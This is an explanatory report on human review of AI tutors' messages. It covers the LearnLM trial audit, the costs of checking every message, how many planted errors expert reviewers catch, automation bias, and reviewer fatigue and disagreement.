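Asking students whether the tutor made mistakes also gives a poor estimate of the error rate. In *WIP* (2025), a study of an AI tutor for circuit analysis, one of 66 responses to a question about the tutor's feedback reported errors. Another student wrote that the tutor had rejected an answer identical to the one it showed as correct, but the researchers categorized this comment as "Other". *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024) describes an AI assistant for video lectures. Most users said they had noticed no wrong answers, and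 none pointed out an error in their messages to the assistant. The researchers didn't think people new to the material could reliably spot errors, so they had two machine learning experts check the answers. Most answers contained no factual errors, but some were unrelated to the lecture and could have misled users.

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, students usually explained away or played down the mistakes they noticed, whether they thought the tutor was human or AI. One student, whose AI tutor had accepted a wrong answer, called the mistake "expected".

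Weighting can't turn the number of reports into an error rate, because nobody knows how likely each student is to report an error. In the statistics study, people who weren't native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. A service that sent its reviewers wherever complaints were most common would tend to neglect these students.

A tutor's design can make errors easier to notice. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that shorter answers helped learners detect logical errors. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led them to accept fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

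## What happens when experts check every message?

When experts read every message before the student does, the only errors that reach students are the ones the experts overlook. The share of errors caught therefore equals the reviewers' sensitivity, and no sample or filter can catch a larger share with the same reviewers. In a British trial, experienced teachers checked all 3,617 messages that an AI tutor drafted. They sent about three-quarters of them unchanged and corrected five factual errors. Nobody seems to have reread the unchanged messages, so the number of errors the teachers overlooked is unknown.

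### The LearnLM trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial of LearnLM that Google and Eedi ran from 13 May to 30 June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a pre-written hint whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong. The other 74 received a text chat instead. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor worked alone or supervised LearnLM. The student's screen looked the same either way, although the researchers had told students that tutors might use AI.

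Of the 17 tutors, 15 had taught for at least six years. The tutors had to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it as their own. They approved 2,691 drafts (74.4%) without changes and edited or rewrote the other 926. Most changes were small, with a median of 59 characters.

The most common reason for a change was pacing (44.3%). The researchers had told LearnLM to guide students with questions, and it often kept asking them after a student had understood. When one student chose the right option, for example, LearnLM drafted a question asking why it was right, and the tutor replaced it with her own short explanation. Another 33.6% of changes made a message clearer or fitted it better to the problem, and 19.5% adjusted its tone. Tutors also deleted many emojis.

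### What the audit covered

After the trial, a review of the tutors' changes found no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.14% of all drafts. One was in a LearnLM question asking a student to confirm that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, which the tutor changed to 3. Three drafts had a detail of the student's work or answer wrong, such as a request for "those three numbers" when there were two. The fifth contained a stray word in Chinese.

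The researchers also report that tutors approved 76.4% of drafts with "zero or minimal edits", meaning changes of at most two characters. Correcting a 2 to a 3 changes only one character, so this figure can include drafts that contained a mathematical error.

The researchers write that they audited the full set of drafts, but their methods section and appendix describe a review of only the 926 that tutors changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a reason for each change, and two researchers turned the suggestions into a list of categories. Two expert tutors then compared each original draft with the final message, and a researcher checked the results. Tutors flagged harmful or false content as part of this work. The researchers counted the 2,691 drafts that tutors had approved unchanged, but the report doesn't describe anyone rereading them.

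If nobody audited the messages that supervisors left unchanged, the 0.14% covers only drafts that a supervisor had already changed. An error that a supervisor overlooked would normally be in an unchanged message, where the audit couldn't find it. If the supervisors noticed half of the factual errors, LearnLM made about ten and students received five of them. If they noticed one in five, it made about 25 and students received 20. Similarly, the upper limit of 0.083% for harmful content, based on 3,617 clean messages, assumes that supervisors overlooked nothing harmful.

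The count also depends on what the auditors called an error. Tutors made about 311 changes for factual or contextual clarity, but the audit counted only five drafts as factually wrong. In one clarity edit, LearnLM had asked a student what subtracting 0 from 20 meant in the context of a graph, and the tutor instead asked how many students were in the class. Another auditor might reasonably have called some of the drafts edited for clarity misleading.

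Rereading all 2,691 unchanged messages would help to settle the question. It would take about 22 hours, guessing half a minute per message. A random sample of 300 would take less than three hours, but even if it contained no errors, up to about 1% of all the unchanged messages (27) could still be wrong. Someone other than the tutors who approved the messages should reread them, because a tutor who didn't know that a statement was false would probably approve it again.

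Eedi overstates the trial's safety record. Its newsletter about the trial, *AI in Education #7*, describes "over 3,000 conversations" without a safeguarding problem, but 3,617 is the number of messages. The main analysis includes 467 conversations with LearnLM. By the rule of three, 3,000 conversations without a problem would put the upper limit on the rate of such problems at 0.1%, while 467 put it at about 0.64%.

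### What students learned

The researchers measured learning in three ways. The table shows 95% credible intervals in brackets. If the researchers' statistical model is right, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate.

| Success after a wrong answer | LearnLM with a supervisor | Human tutor alone | Pre-written hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) |
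| Any later question in the unit | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) |
| First question of the next unit | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) |

Both kinds of chat clearly beat the hints on the first two measures. On the third, which attracted attention, supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors. The interval for that difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, and the researchers put the probability that LearnLM was really better at 93.6%. The result is promising but doesn't rule out a difference of zero.

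The true uncertainty may also be greater, because the 704 chats compared came from at most 74 students. The analysis adjusts for how well each student did before the trial, but it doesn't appear to otherwise account for several chats coming from the same student.

Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, suspects that LearnLM did well because it made students work out their own mistakes, while human tutors tended to diagnose the problem and fix it quickly. The tutors' changes removed errors, but if she is right, they also cut short some of the questioning that may have helped.

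These results are for LearnLM and a teacher working together, and the trial didn't test LearnLM alone. *Research Notes*, a Stanford summary of the trial, still takes the 76.4% approval rate as a sign that AI "can function as a reliable instructional tool on its own". A typical chat had about eight turns, so if tutors changed a random quarter of drafts, about nine chats in ten would include at least one change. The real share is probably lower because some chats needed several changes, but teachers must have steered many students' conversations. Those changes also affected later drafts, since LearnLM worked from the conversation so far. Without supervision, LearnLM might have made more mistakes than the 3,617 drafts contain.

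No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, a commentary from outside the project, points out that supervisors removed the errors, so the learning results can't show what harm the errors would have done. It also estimates that without supervision, a student who received 50 messages a lesson, with five lessons a week for 35 weeks, would see about 12 errors a year at an error rate of 0.14%. If the supervisors noticed only half of LearnLM's errors, the student would see about 25.

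### Why approval rates differ

An instructor at EPFL, a Swiss university, approved far fewer AI answers than Eedi's tutors did. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that answered questions on the discussion forum of a first-year calculus course in autumn 2025. By 25 November, 154 students had asked 569 questions. The model replied almost immediately, and the instructor reviewed each answer within 24 hours.

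| Instructor's decision | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Endorsed unchanged | 26.3% |
| Edited | 1.4% |
| Kept, with a comment added | 27.6% |
| Deleted | 44.7% |

The instructor said that most deleted answers were correct but too complicated, or addressed a different question from the one the student meant to ask. Fewer were deleted for factual errors. Edits were rare because correcting the model's text often took more effort than adding a comment or writing a new answer.

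An earlier test also suggests that inaccuracy was not the main reason the instructor approved only about a quarter of the model's answers. Before the course began, five calculus instructors judged the model's answers to 150 past questions. They rated 75.3% as fully correct and another 12% as mostly correct, but they preferred the human instructor's original answer in 64% of cases. The model gave students the kind of reply they wanted, such as a hint or a quick confirmation, less than half of the time. These figures can't be compared exactly with the instructor's decisions, because the test used past questions and the developers changed the system during the term.

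Several differences between the two settings probably contribute to the gap:

- **The task.** LearnLM wrote short messages about a multiple-choice question, and the platform told it the correct answer and the student's likely misconception. The forum model wrote full explanations in reply to open questions, some of them photographs of handwritten notes, so it had many more ways to go wrong.
- **The model.** LearnLM was a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the EPFL team deliberately chose a small model that a university could afford to run itself.
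- **The cost of saying no.** An Eedi tutor who rejected a draft had to write another while the student waited. The EPFL instructor could delete an answer and reply later.
- **The reviewer's standard.** Eedi's tutors handled brief private chats on a platform's questions. The EPFL instructor was responsible for the whole course, and every answer stayed on a forum where other students could read it.

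"Approval" is ambiguous in these studies. The EPFL instructor kept 55.3% of answers in some form and endorsed 26.3% unchanged. Eedi's tutors had no button for "acceptable, but I would add something", so they had to approve such a draft or edit it.

An approval rate therefore doesn't measure accuracy, because strict reviewers will reject correct messages and careless ones will approve wrong ones. A high rate may also reflect automation bias, since a tutor who has seen dozens of good drafts has less reason to examine the next one closely.

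Older studies are an especially poor guide to what reviewers would approve now. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which experts discarded between 25% and 47% of the hints written by GPT-3.5, depending on the topic. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and much better models have long since replaced it. The study also illustrates a form of full review that takes less work. Once experts have checked a hint, any number of students can use it, whereas experts have to check a tutor's replies in every conversation.

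At EPFL, a student could read a bad answer up to a day before the instructor deleted it, so checking everything did not protect students in the same way as at Eedi. Many questions came at weekends, when instructors were less available. In a survey of 105 students who had used the forum, 39% said they trusted the model enough to use its answers without always checking them. The instructors who tested the model had warned that its errors tended to be subtle.

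### What full review costs

Supervising LearnLM was slightly cheaper than tutoring without it in a small simulation that Google and Eedi ran after the trial. Six tutors worked as usual while six others played students, opening a new chat every minute until the working tutor pressed a help button or left the chats inactive for more than a minute.

Supervised chats took longer, averaging 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9 for a tutor alone. But tutors could handle 3.5 of them at once, compared with 2.3 chats without LearnLM. That works out at 41.2 chats an hour instead of 35.4. With tutors paid £35.29 an hour, the cost per chat falls from £0.997 to £0.861. LearnLM itself accounts for less than half a penny of the £0.861, so a cheaper model would save almost nothing.

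At 41.2 chats an hour, a tutor has about 87 seconds for each chat. With eight drafts per chat, the tutor has about 11 seconds per draft to read the student's message, check the draft and make any changes. This may be enough for a one-line question about a familiar problem, but nobody measured how many errors tutors overlooked at that speed.

The estimate is probably optimistic, because the researchers recorded how many chats each tutor had open when they became overwhelmed, and few people could keep that up for a whole school day. The estimate also assumes a steady stream of students, so it leaves out the time tutors spend on call with nobody to help. The researchers call the test informal.

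Longer answers take much more time to check. The EPFL instructor needed about 3.5 hours to rate 40 answers for correctness, relevance and completeness, or just over five minutes each. At that pace, reviewing answers to all 569 forum questions would take about 50 hours. Deciding whether to keep an answer is probably quicker than rating it on three scales, but the study doesn't report how long the instructor spent on reviews during the term.

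Even at Eedi's pace, a large service would need many reviewers to check every message. If Khan Academy's 15 million conversations over six months had been as short as Eedi's, checking every message before sending it would have taken about 364,000 hours. That is the work of roughly 400 full-time employees, who would all have to be available when students were.

### The next trials

Eedi and Google DeepMind kept full review in their second trial, in spring 2026. Eedi's *Launched* describes a trial with 1,525 students in ten British secondary schools and four kinds of support: standard lesson content, human tutors, an AI tutor given the student's current mistake, and one also given the student's history. A human tutor reviewed, edited or rejected every AI message before the student saw it.

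The design fixes some weaknesses of the LearnLM trial. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each student would get the same kind of support from April to June, and the main outcome would be the score on STAR Maths, a standardised test from another company. The researchers could then see whether small gains add up over a term. Tutors would rotate between the groups from day to day, so a few unusually good tutors could not raise the results of just one group.

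But no group used an AI tutor without supervision, so the trial can't show how much difference the supervisors make. The registered outcomes also don't include how many errors supervisors miss. Eedi expected results by September 2026, but they do not appear to have been public by early December.

It is unclear whether full review continues in a much larger trial that began in September 2026. Goel's registration, *Bridging the Gap* (2026), describes a Harvard-led study of Eedi with about 15,000 pupils in 28 British schools. In each school, some year groups use Eedi for the 2026–27 school year and others carry on as usual. An AI tutor starts a conversation after a wrong answer, and a live human tutor joins if the pupil asks for help. The registration doesn't mention anyone checking the AI tutor's messages before pupils see them. Neither does J-PAL's summary, also titled *Bridging the Gap*,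 which is based on a smaller plan of about 5,900 pupils.

In the LearnLM trial, each student in the tutoring group had nearly two chats a week after wrong answers. If the roughly 7,500 pupils using Eedi in the Harvard-led trial did the same, tutors would have about 14,000 chats to supervise each week. Even at the simulation's pace, supervising them all would take about 340 hours and cost £12,000 a week, and nearly all of the work would fall within school hours.

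Eedi has said it eventually wants to stop checking every message. In its newsletter, Groot describes a future in which the AI tutor works independently and software alerts a human moderator when a conversation goes off track. Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026) describes a planned trial with at least 500 American students. It says Eedi's model uses "human-in-the-loop supervision", the newsletter's term for checking every message, so the change may be gradual.

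In flagged review, a moderator responds only to alerts. Software that looks for conversations going off track would probably have missed the friendly, on-topic draft that wrongly gave 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9.

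## How many errors do reviewers catch when they look?

Reviewers miss many of the errors in the outputs they read. In the two experiments most similar to reviewing an AI tutor's outputs, people with relevant expertise caught between a quarter and a half of the errors researchers had planted. Neither experiment used a tutor's messages, so the figures are only a rough guide to the reviewer sensitivity (s) a tutoring service can expect.

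As the LearnLM trial illustrates, approval counts don't measure how many errors reviewers catch. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026), 117 teachers left AI feedback unchanged in 77.8% of 1,349 cases. Half of the teachers changed fewer than 6% of the messages they reviewed, while the most active tenth changed about two-thirds. The teachers who changed almost nothing may have been careless or may have had little to fix.

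Reviewers' own accounts don't show how many errors they catch either. One educator in *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), an interview study, expected AI material to contain errors and said "we always double check". But people can double-check everything and still miss many errors. Planting errors avoids this problem because the researchers know exactly which errors there are to find.

### Teachers checking an AI's scores

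In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an LLM judge that scores teaching videos. They recruited twelve people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan. Each person watched twelve videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and scored every video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The participants then saw the judge's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each one.

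The researchers had changed some of the judge's scores by at least two points. They told the raters that the assistant could be wrong and to verify its scores, but not that anyone had altered them. The researchers discarded altered scores that were unclear or impossible to check from the video, which left 26 planted errors.

The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 51% of the inflated scores and 40% of the unfairly low ones. Larger errors were easier to catch. The raters caught 29% of two-point errors and 41% of three-point errors, but even when a score was off by four points, the most the scale allows, they objected only 55% of the time.

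If a tutoring service's reviewers performed like this on 1,000 messages with 40 serious errors, they would catch about 18 of the errors, miss the other 22, and mark 96 sound messages as wrong.

The task was harder than reviewing a tutor in some ways and easier in others. Whether a video's pace suits a student is partly a matter of opinion, so a score that is two points off is harder to notice than a wrong median. The task was easier because the researchers had removed planted errors that required outside knowledge to spot, and had altered more than a quarter of the scores, so the raters met errors far more often than a tutor's reviewers would. With only 26 errors in twelve videos, a different set could have given a noticeably different result.

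### Doctors checking drafted replies

An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) is closer to review before sending. According to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit the drafts before "sending" them, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors.

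According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. If that is the range across the four errors, five to seven physicians caught each one, a sensitivity of 25% to 35%.

A physician in this experiment did much the same job as a tutor in the LearnLM trial, but medical advice may be harder to check than a question about factors. Four errors are also too few to estimate the rate precisely.

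Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate, whereas the LLM judges were much worse at detecting omissions than false statements. Human reviewers may therefore be especially useful for catching omissions, such as when a tutor overlooks a child's remark about being hit. But the experiment had so few planted errors that the physicians' two rates could have matched by chance.

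Reviewers who miss this many errors have to read far more messages to be likely to catch one. In the earlier example of a service with ten serious errors among 100,000 weekly messages, perfect reviewers would have to read about 26,000 messages for a 95% chance of catching at least one error. Reviewers who notice 44% of errors would have to read about 59,000, and those who notice 30% would have to read about 86,000. Reviewers who notice 25% would have a chance of just over 94% even if they read every message.

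### Errors that take knowledge to recognise

Some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's extractions from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each person checked ten tables, and the researchers analysed the last seven, in which four figures were wrong and three were right.

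| Type of error in the suggestion | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Correct number from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but people had to understand them to see the problem. The same difficulty also caused false alarms. Just 21% accepted a correct suggestion that people could confirm only if they knew the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

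Reviewers of a tutor's messages would probably show a similar pattern. They need only pay attention to notice that the tutor copied 28 as 82, but they have to know the right rule for dividing fractions to spot a wrong one. The participants in this experiment were not experts, however, and more than half of the suggestions they saw in the last seven tables were wrong.

Expertise in a neighbouring subject may not be enough to catch errors. One of the videos in the study by Dong and colleagues contained a real mistake about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narrator said that DNA replication happens in prophase I, but it happens before the division begins. The LLM judge caught the mistake, while all twelve raters accepted the explanation when they first scored the video. One rater commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

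Shared gaps in knowledge limit how much a service can gain by adding reviewers. If two reviewers each have an independent 44% chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 69% of the time, and twelve such reviewers would all miss only about one error in a thousand. But if nobody on the team knows when DNA replicates, adding reviewers does little to catch errors about it. Extra reviewers also add false alarms. If two reviewers each independently flag 10% of sound messages, at least one of them will flag 19% of those messages.

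Reviewers may need the course material as well as subject knowledge. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes a teacher who used AI to write a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI for tests but checked each one against the book. Another teacher warned that AI can present incorrect content in a polished structure, and that a teacher without a grounding in the subject would pass the errors on. A mathematics graduate hired to review a tutor might approve a valid method that the class has not yet learned.

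### Why people accept a wrong answer

People also approve machine outputs that they could have recognised as wrong, a tendency called automation bias, so lack of knowledge can't explain every miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on the risks of advanced AI, says this may happen because users overlook signs of an error, or because they notice them but assume that the system knows better. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias.

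Reviewers may be tempted to take these shortcuts when an AI tutor is usually right. If one message in 10,000 contains a serious error, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will be right 9,999 times out of 10,000. Unless someone plants errors or rereads the approved messages, the reviewer may never learn about the missed error.

The tutor's fluency may make errors harder to catch. When a student teacher is unsure of a method, the explanation often becomes hesitant or muddled, which gives the reader a reason to look more closely. Li and colleagues point out that most public chatbots are confident and eloquent by default, even when they are wrong. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, argue that this conversational fluency intensifies an old problem with automated systems. The idea is plausible but has had little direct testing. *Augmentation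 or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no study that tested it.

People defer to other people as well as to machines. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work and asked what grade it deserved. The work was always marked 5 out of 10 but deserved either 8 or 2. The teachers could easily work out the right grade from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had.

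Teachers who saw a colleague's harsh grade gave grades that were, on average, 1.4 points from the correct one, compared with 1.6 points for teachers who saw an AI's harsh grade. These averages differ by about 14%, but after adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimate that the AI label increased the distance by 22%. When the grade they saw was too generous, teachers were 1.8 to 1.9 points off, and the label made no clear difference.

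The AI label had a modest effect in one direction, and a wrong grade was still influential even when it came from a person. Part of the problem is probably anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A service can't avoid this by hiding that an AI wrote the messages. The result for harsh grades matters for tutoring because a tutor that marks a correct answer wrong is making the same kind of error, and a teacher may accept its judgment as rigorous.

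These teachers graded one invented exercise in a survey for a €0.50 donation to charity, so they had less reason to be careful than when grading their own students. They also had the correct answers in front of them, which reviewers of an AI tutor's outputs often won't have.

### Do experts resist automation bias?

Experts usually resist it better than beginners, but not always well. The review of AI and doctors' reasoning describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

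| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done without any suggestion, so some of the drop in accuracy may reflect help from the right suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones.

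In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. In some of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false marks. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This last result is encouraging, but nine readers are too few to show that experience offers complete protection.

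Larger differences in training had a similar effect in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

Other studies of experts report low rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgement. In another 29, the AI's estimate led them to correct a mistake. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so 7% understates how often experts abandoned a correct judgement when the AI was wrong.

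*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no automation bias in four. All four studies without it used experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the nine with it used online workers, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that much of the bias may come from participants who had no incentive to check carefully.

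In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75, though, and it could not have given anyone the knowledge they lacked. A teacher who will face the student's parents has a much stronger reason to be careful. Familiarity with the task may also matter more than the incentive.

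The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions were also experts doing a familiar task, so this explanation has limits. An experienced mathematics teacher checking replies about fractions may well catch more than 44% of errors, but a service would have to plant errors to find out.

Distrust of AI also seems to help. In the emissions experiment, people with less favourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy switched from a correct answer to an AI's wrong one 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. The cadets' training did not appear to make them more willing to accept correct advice. A tutoring service may benefit from a sceptical reviewer despite some extra false alarms, as long as a colleague has time to check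 them.

### Judging first

Reviewers can reduce automation bias by deciding on their own answer before they see the AI's. For example, a reviewer would solve 2(x + 3) = 14 before reading the tutor's "Close!" to the student who correctly answered 4.

The available tests are not very encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) gave 192 people four difficult two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They answered alone, then discussed each question with an older OpenAI model and could change their answer. They knew the model was usually but not always right.

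Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. People would have done better by simply accepting its answers.

The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model's own answer was wrong for exactly one, which gave 192 chances to catch an error. People ended with the right answer in 72 of them (37.5%), but in 20 of those 72 the model had switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. After reading the transcripts, the researchers found only 40 cases (21% of the 192) in which people had exposed contradictions or worked out the answer from the model's responses.

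These people were not experts, and most had little information for their first judgement. The raters in the video experiment had more experience and also scored everything before they saw the judge's scores, yet they missed more than half of the planted errors. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so judging first may have helped, but not enough.

The video raters changed their own score in 21% of the 312 cases in which they saw a planted error. Only 17% of those changes moved towards the error, so the planted errors misled them about 11 times. Many raters failed to object to a wrong score but kept their own, better one.

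A tutoring service could ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the AI tutor's message, then have software compare the two. This would catch some errors that reviewers might otherwise let through. It would work for equations and medians but not for judging whether a remark about home is a sign of danger. It would also take longer, so it may suit reviewing a small sample better than reviewing by a human tutor who has 11 seconds per draft.

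### Warnings, time and effort

Telling reviewers that an AI makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to make them catch those mistakes. The raters in the video experiment knew that the AI could be wrong, and so did the people who discussed law and medicine with the OpenAI model. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

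None of these experiments compared reviewers who knew the true error rate with reviewers who did not. Knowing the rate might help reviewers catch more errors when errors are common. If only one message in 10,000 is wrong, knowing the rate could lead them to catch fewer, since a reviewer may reasonably conclude that the next message is fine.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends accurate expectations and slow, deliberate thinking. It also reports that people's early experiences with a system shape how they use it later. The emissions experiment tested a version of this idea by making the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, but this made no difference to how people handled the next seven. Three examples may have been too few to change anyone's opinion of AI.

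The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers do better when they slow down. In the emissions experiment, people spent almost the same time on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). Time and accuracy were unrelated in a simple comparison, but after adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that slower people caught more errors and also rejected more correct figures. Nobody had told them to slow down, so careful people may simply have taken longer. The medical experts who examined tissue samples showed automation bias at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure, but when it occurred, their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. Giving reviewers more time could therefore make their mistakes smaller without making them less frequent.

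The effort needed to report an error also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In the emissions experiment, some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a figure rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy was no worse, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions.

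A service whose main aim is to catch serious errors should therefore let reviewers mark a message as doubtful with one click and leave the correction to someone else. This is harder to arrange when reviewers check messages before they are sent.

A button like this could also help reviewers who notice a problem but don't act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee radiologists who saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed the patient's care to follow the AI. Someone reviewing an AI tutor's conversations might likewise suspect that a student is in danger but close the conversation because the software rated it as low risk.

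Software that helps reviewers could instead withhold its suggestion when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this approach reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician wrongly rules out a problem. That trade-off might be acceptable when reviewers check tone, but it would be a bad one when they check for signs of abuse, because missing abuse is much worse than raising a false alarm.

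### Do reviewers agree on what an error is?

Reviewers often disagree, especially about the quality of teaching. The raters in the video experiment had an agreement score of 0.38 before they saw the judge's scores. The measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is

α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement between the raters and D_e is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Complete agreement gives 1, and chance gives 0. A score of 0.38 means that the raters disagreed 62% as much as they would have by chance.

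In *Partnering with AI* (2025), teachers rated 55 of 60 pieces of AI feedback on students' programs as correct and the other five as partly correct. They disagreed more about the feedback's quality as teaching. For example, one thought the term "Stack Overflow" was too advanced for the students, and another did not. If a service counts unsuitable language as an error, the number of errors it finds will depend on which teacher reviews the feedback.

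Agreement among the video raters rose to 0.50 after they saw the judge's scores, but the same suggestion may have influenced them all. Beck and colleagues warn that such agreement can make AI-assisted work look better than it is. The raters' scores did move closer to the researchers' reference scores, from an average distance of 0.87 points to 0.73. But the researcher who set the reference scores had read the judge's comments, and the gain was smaller when the reference came only from the raters' own first scores. The meiosis video shows that people can also agree on a mistake without AI.

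A written guide with definitions and examples can make reviewers more consistent. In Fox and colleagues' study of clinical notes, two clinicians used such a guide to grade the severity of 32 problems. They matched the reference grade in 25 cases and were one grade away in the other seven. The clinicians graded different problems, so the results show that each could follow the guide, but not how often they would agree on the same problem. One of the clinicians co-wrote the study.

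Two language models that graded the importance of medical facts without a guide agreed barely more than they would have by chance (0.18 on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale). With the guide, two models reached 0.66. The researchers also used different models and more facts the second time, so the guide may account for only part of the improvement.

A tutoring service needs such a guide before it measures sensitivity. Suppose it plants 20 messages that give away a solution, and its reviewers notice all 20 but consider 10 of them acceptable. The measured sensitivity is 50%, even though the reviewers overlooked nothing. A rule about how much a student must attempt before seeing the answer would probably raise it, but slower reading or better concentration would not.

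## Do reviewers get worse as they tire and as errors become rare?

The evidence so far suggests that reviewers miss more because errors are rare than because they are tired. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists twice on the same 50 cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of them when the cancers were scattered through months of ordinary screening, and 12% when half of the cases they read showed cancer. People also get worse at spotting a faint signal when they watch for it for a long time, but it is less clear that they get worse when they read at their own pace. No published study appears to have measured either effect in people who review an AI tutor's messages.

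### Decline during a session

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force noticed that its radar operators became less efficient over a shift. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes the test that Norman Mackworth devised in 1948 to study the problem. People spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps, and had to respond when it occasionally jumped twice as far. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of these jumps. The decline can start sooner. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that it typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

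Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Klein and Feltmate (2025) set out the possibilities in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research. The watcher may become less able to tell a double jump from a single one. Or the watcher may still see the difference but want stronger evidence before responding, in which case false alarms fall along with catches. In one experiment from the 1960s, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. Catches and false alarms both tended to fall with time, while the ability to tell the displays apart stayed the same. Early experiments with a version of the clock test found that this ability fell. Some of the watchers may also have stopped looking, which is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations.

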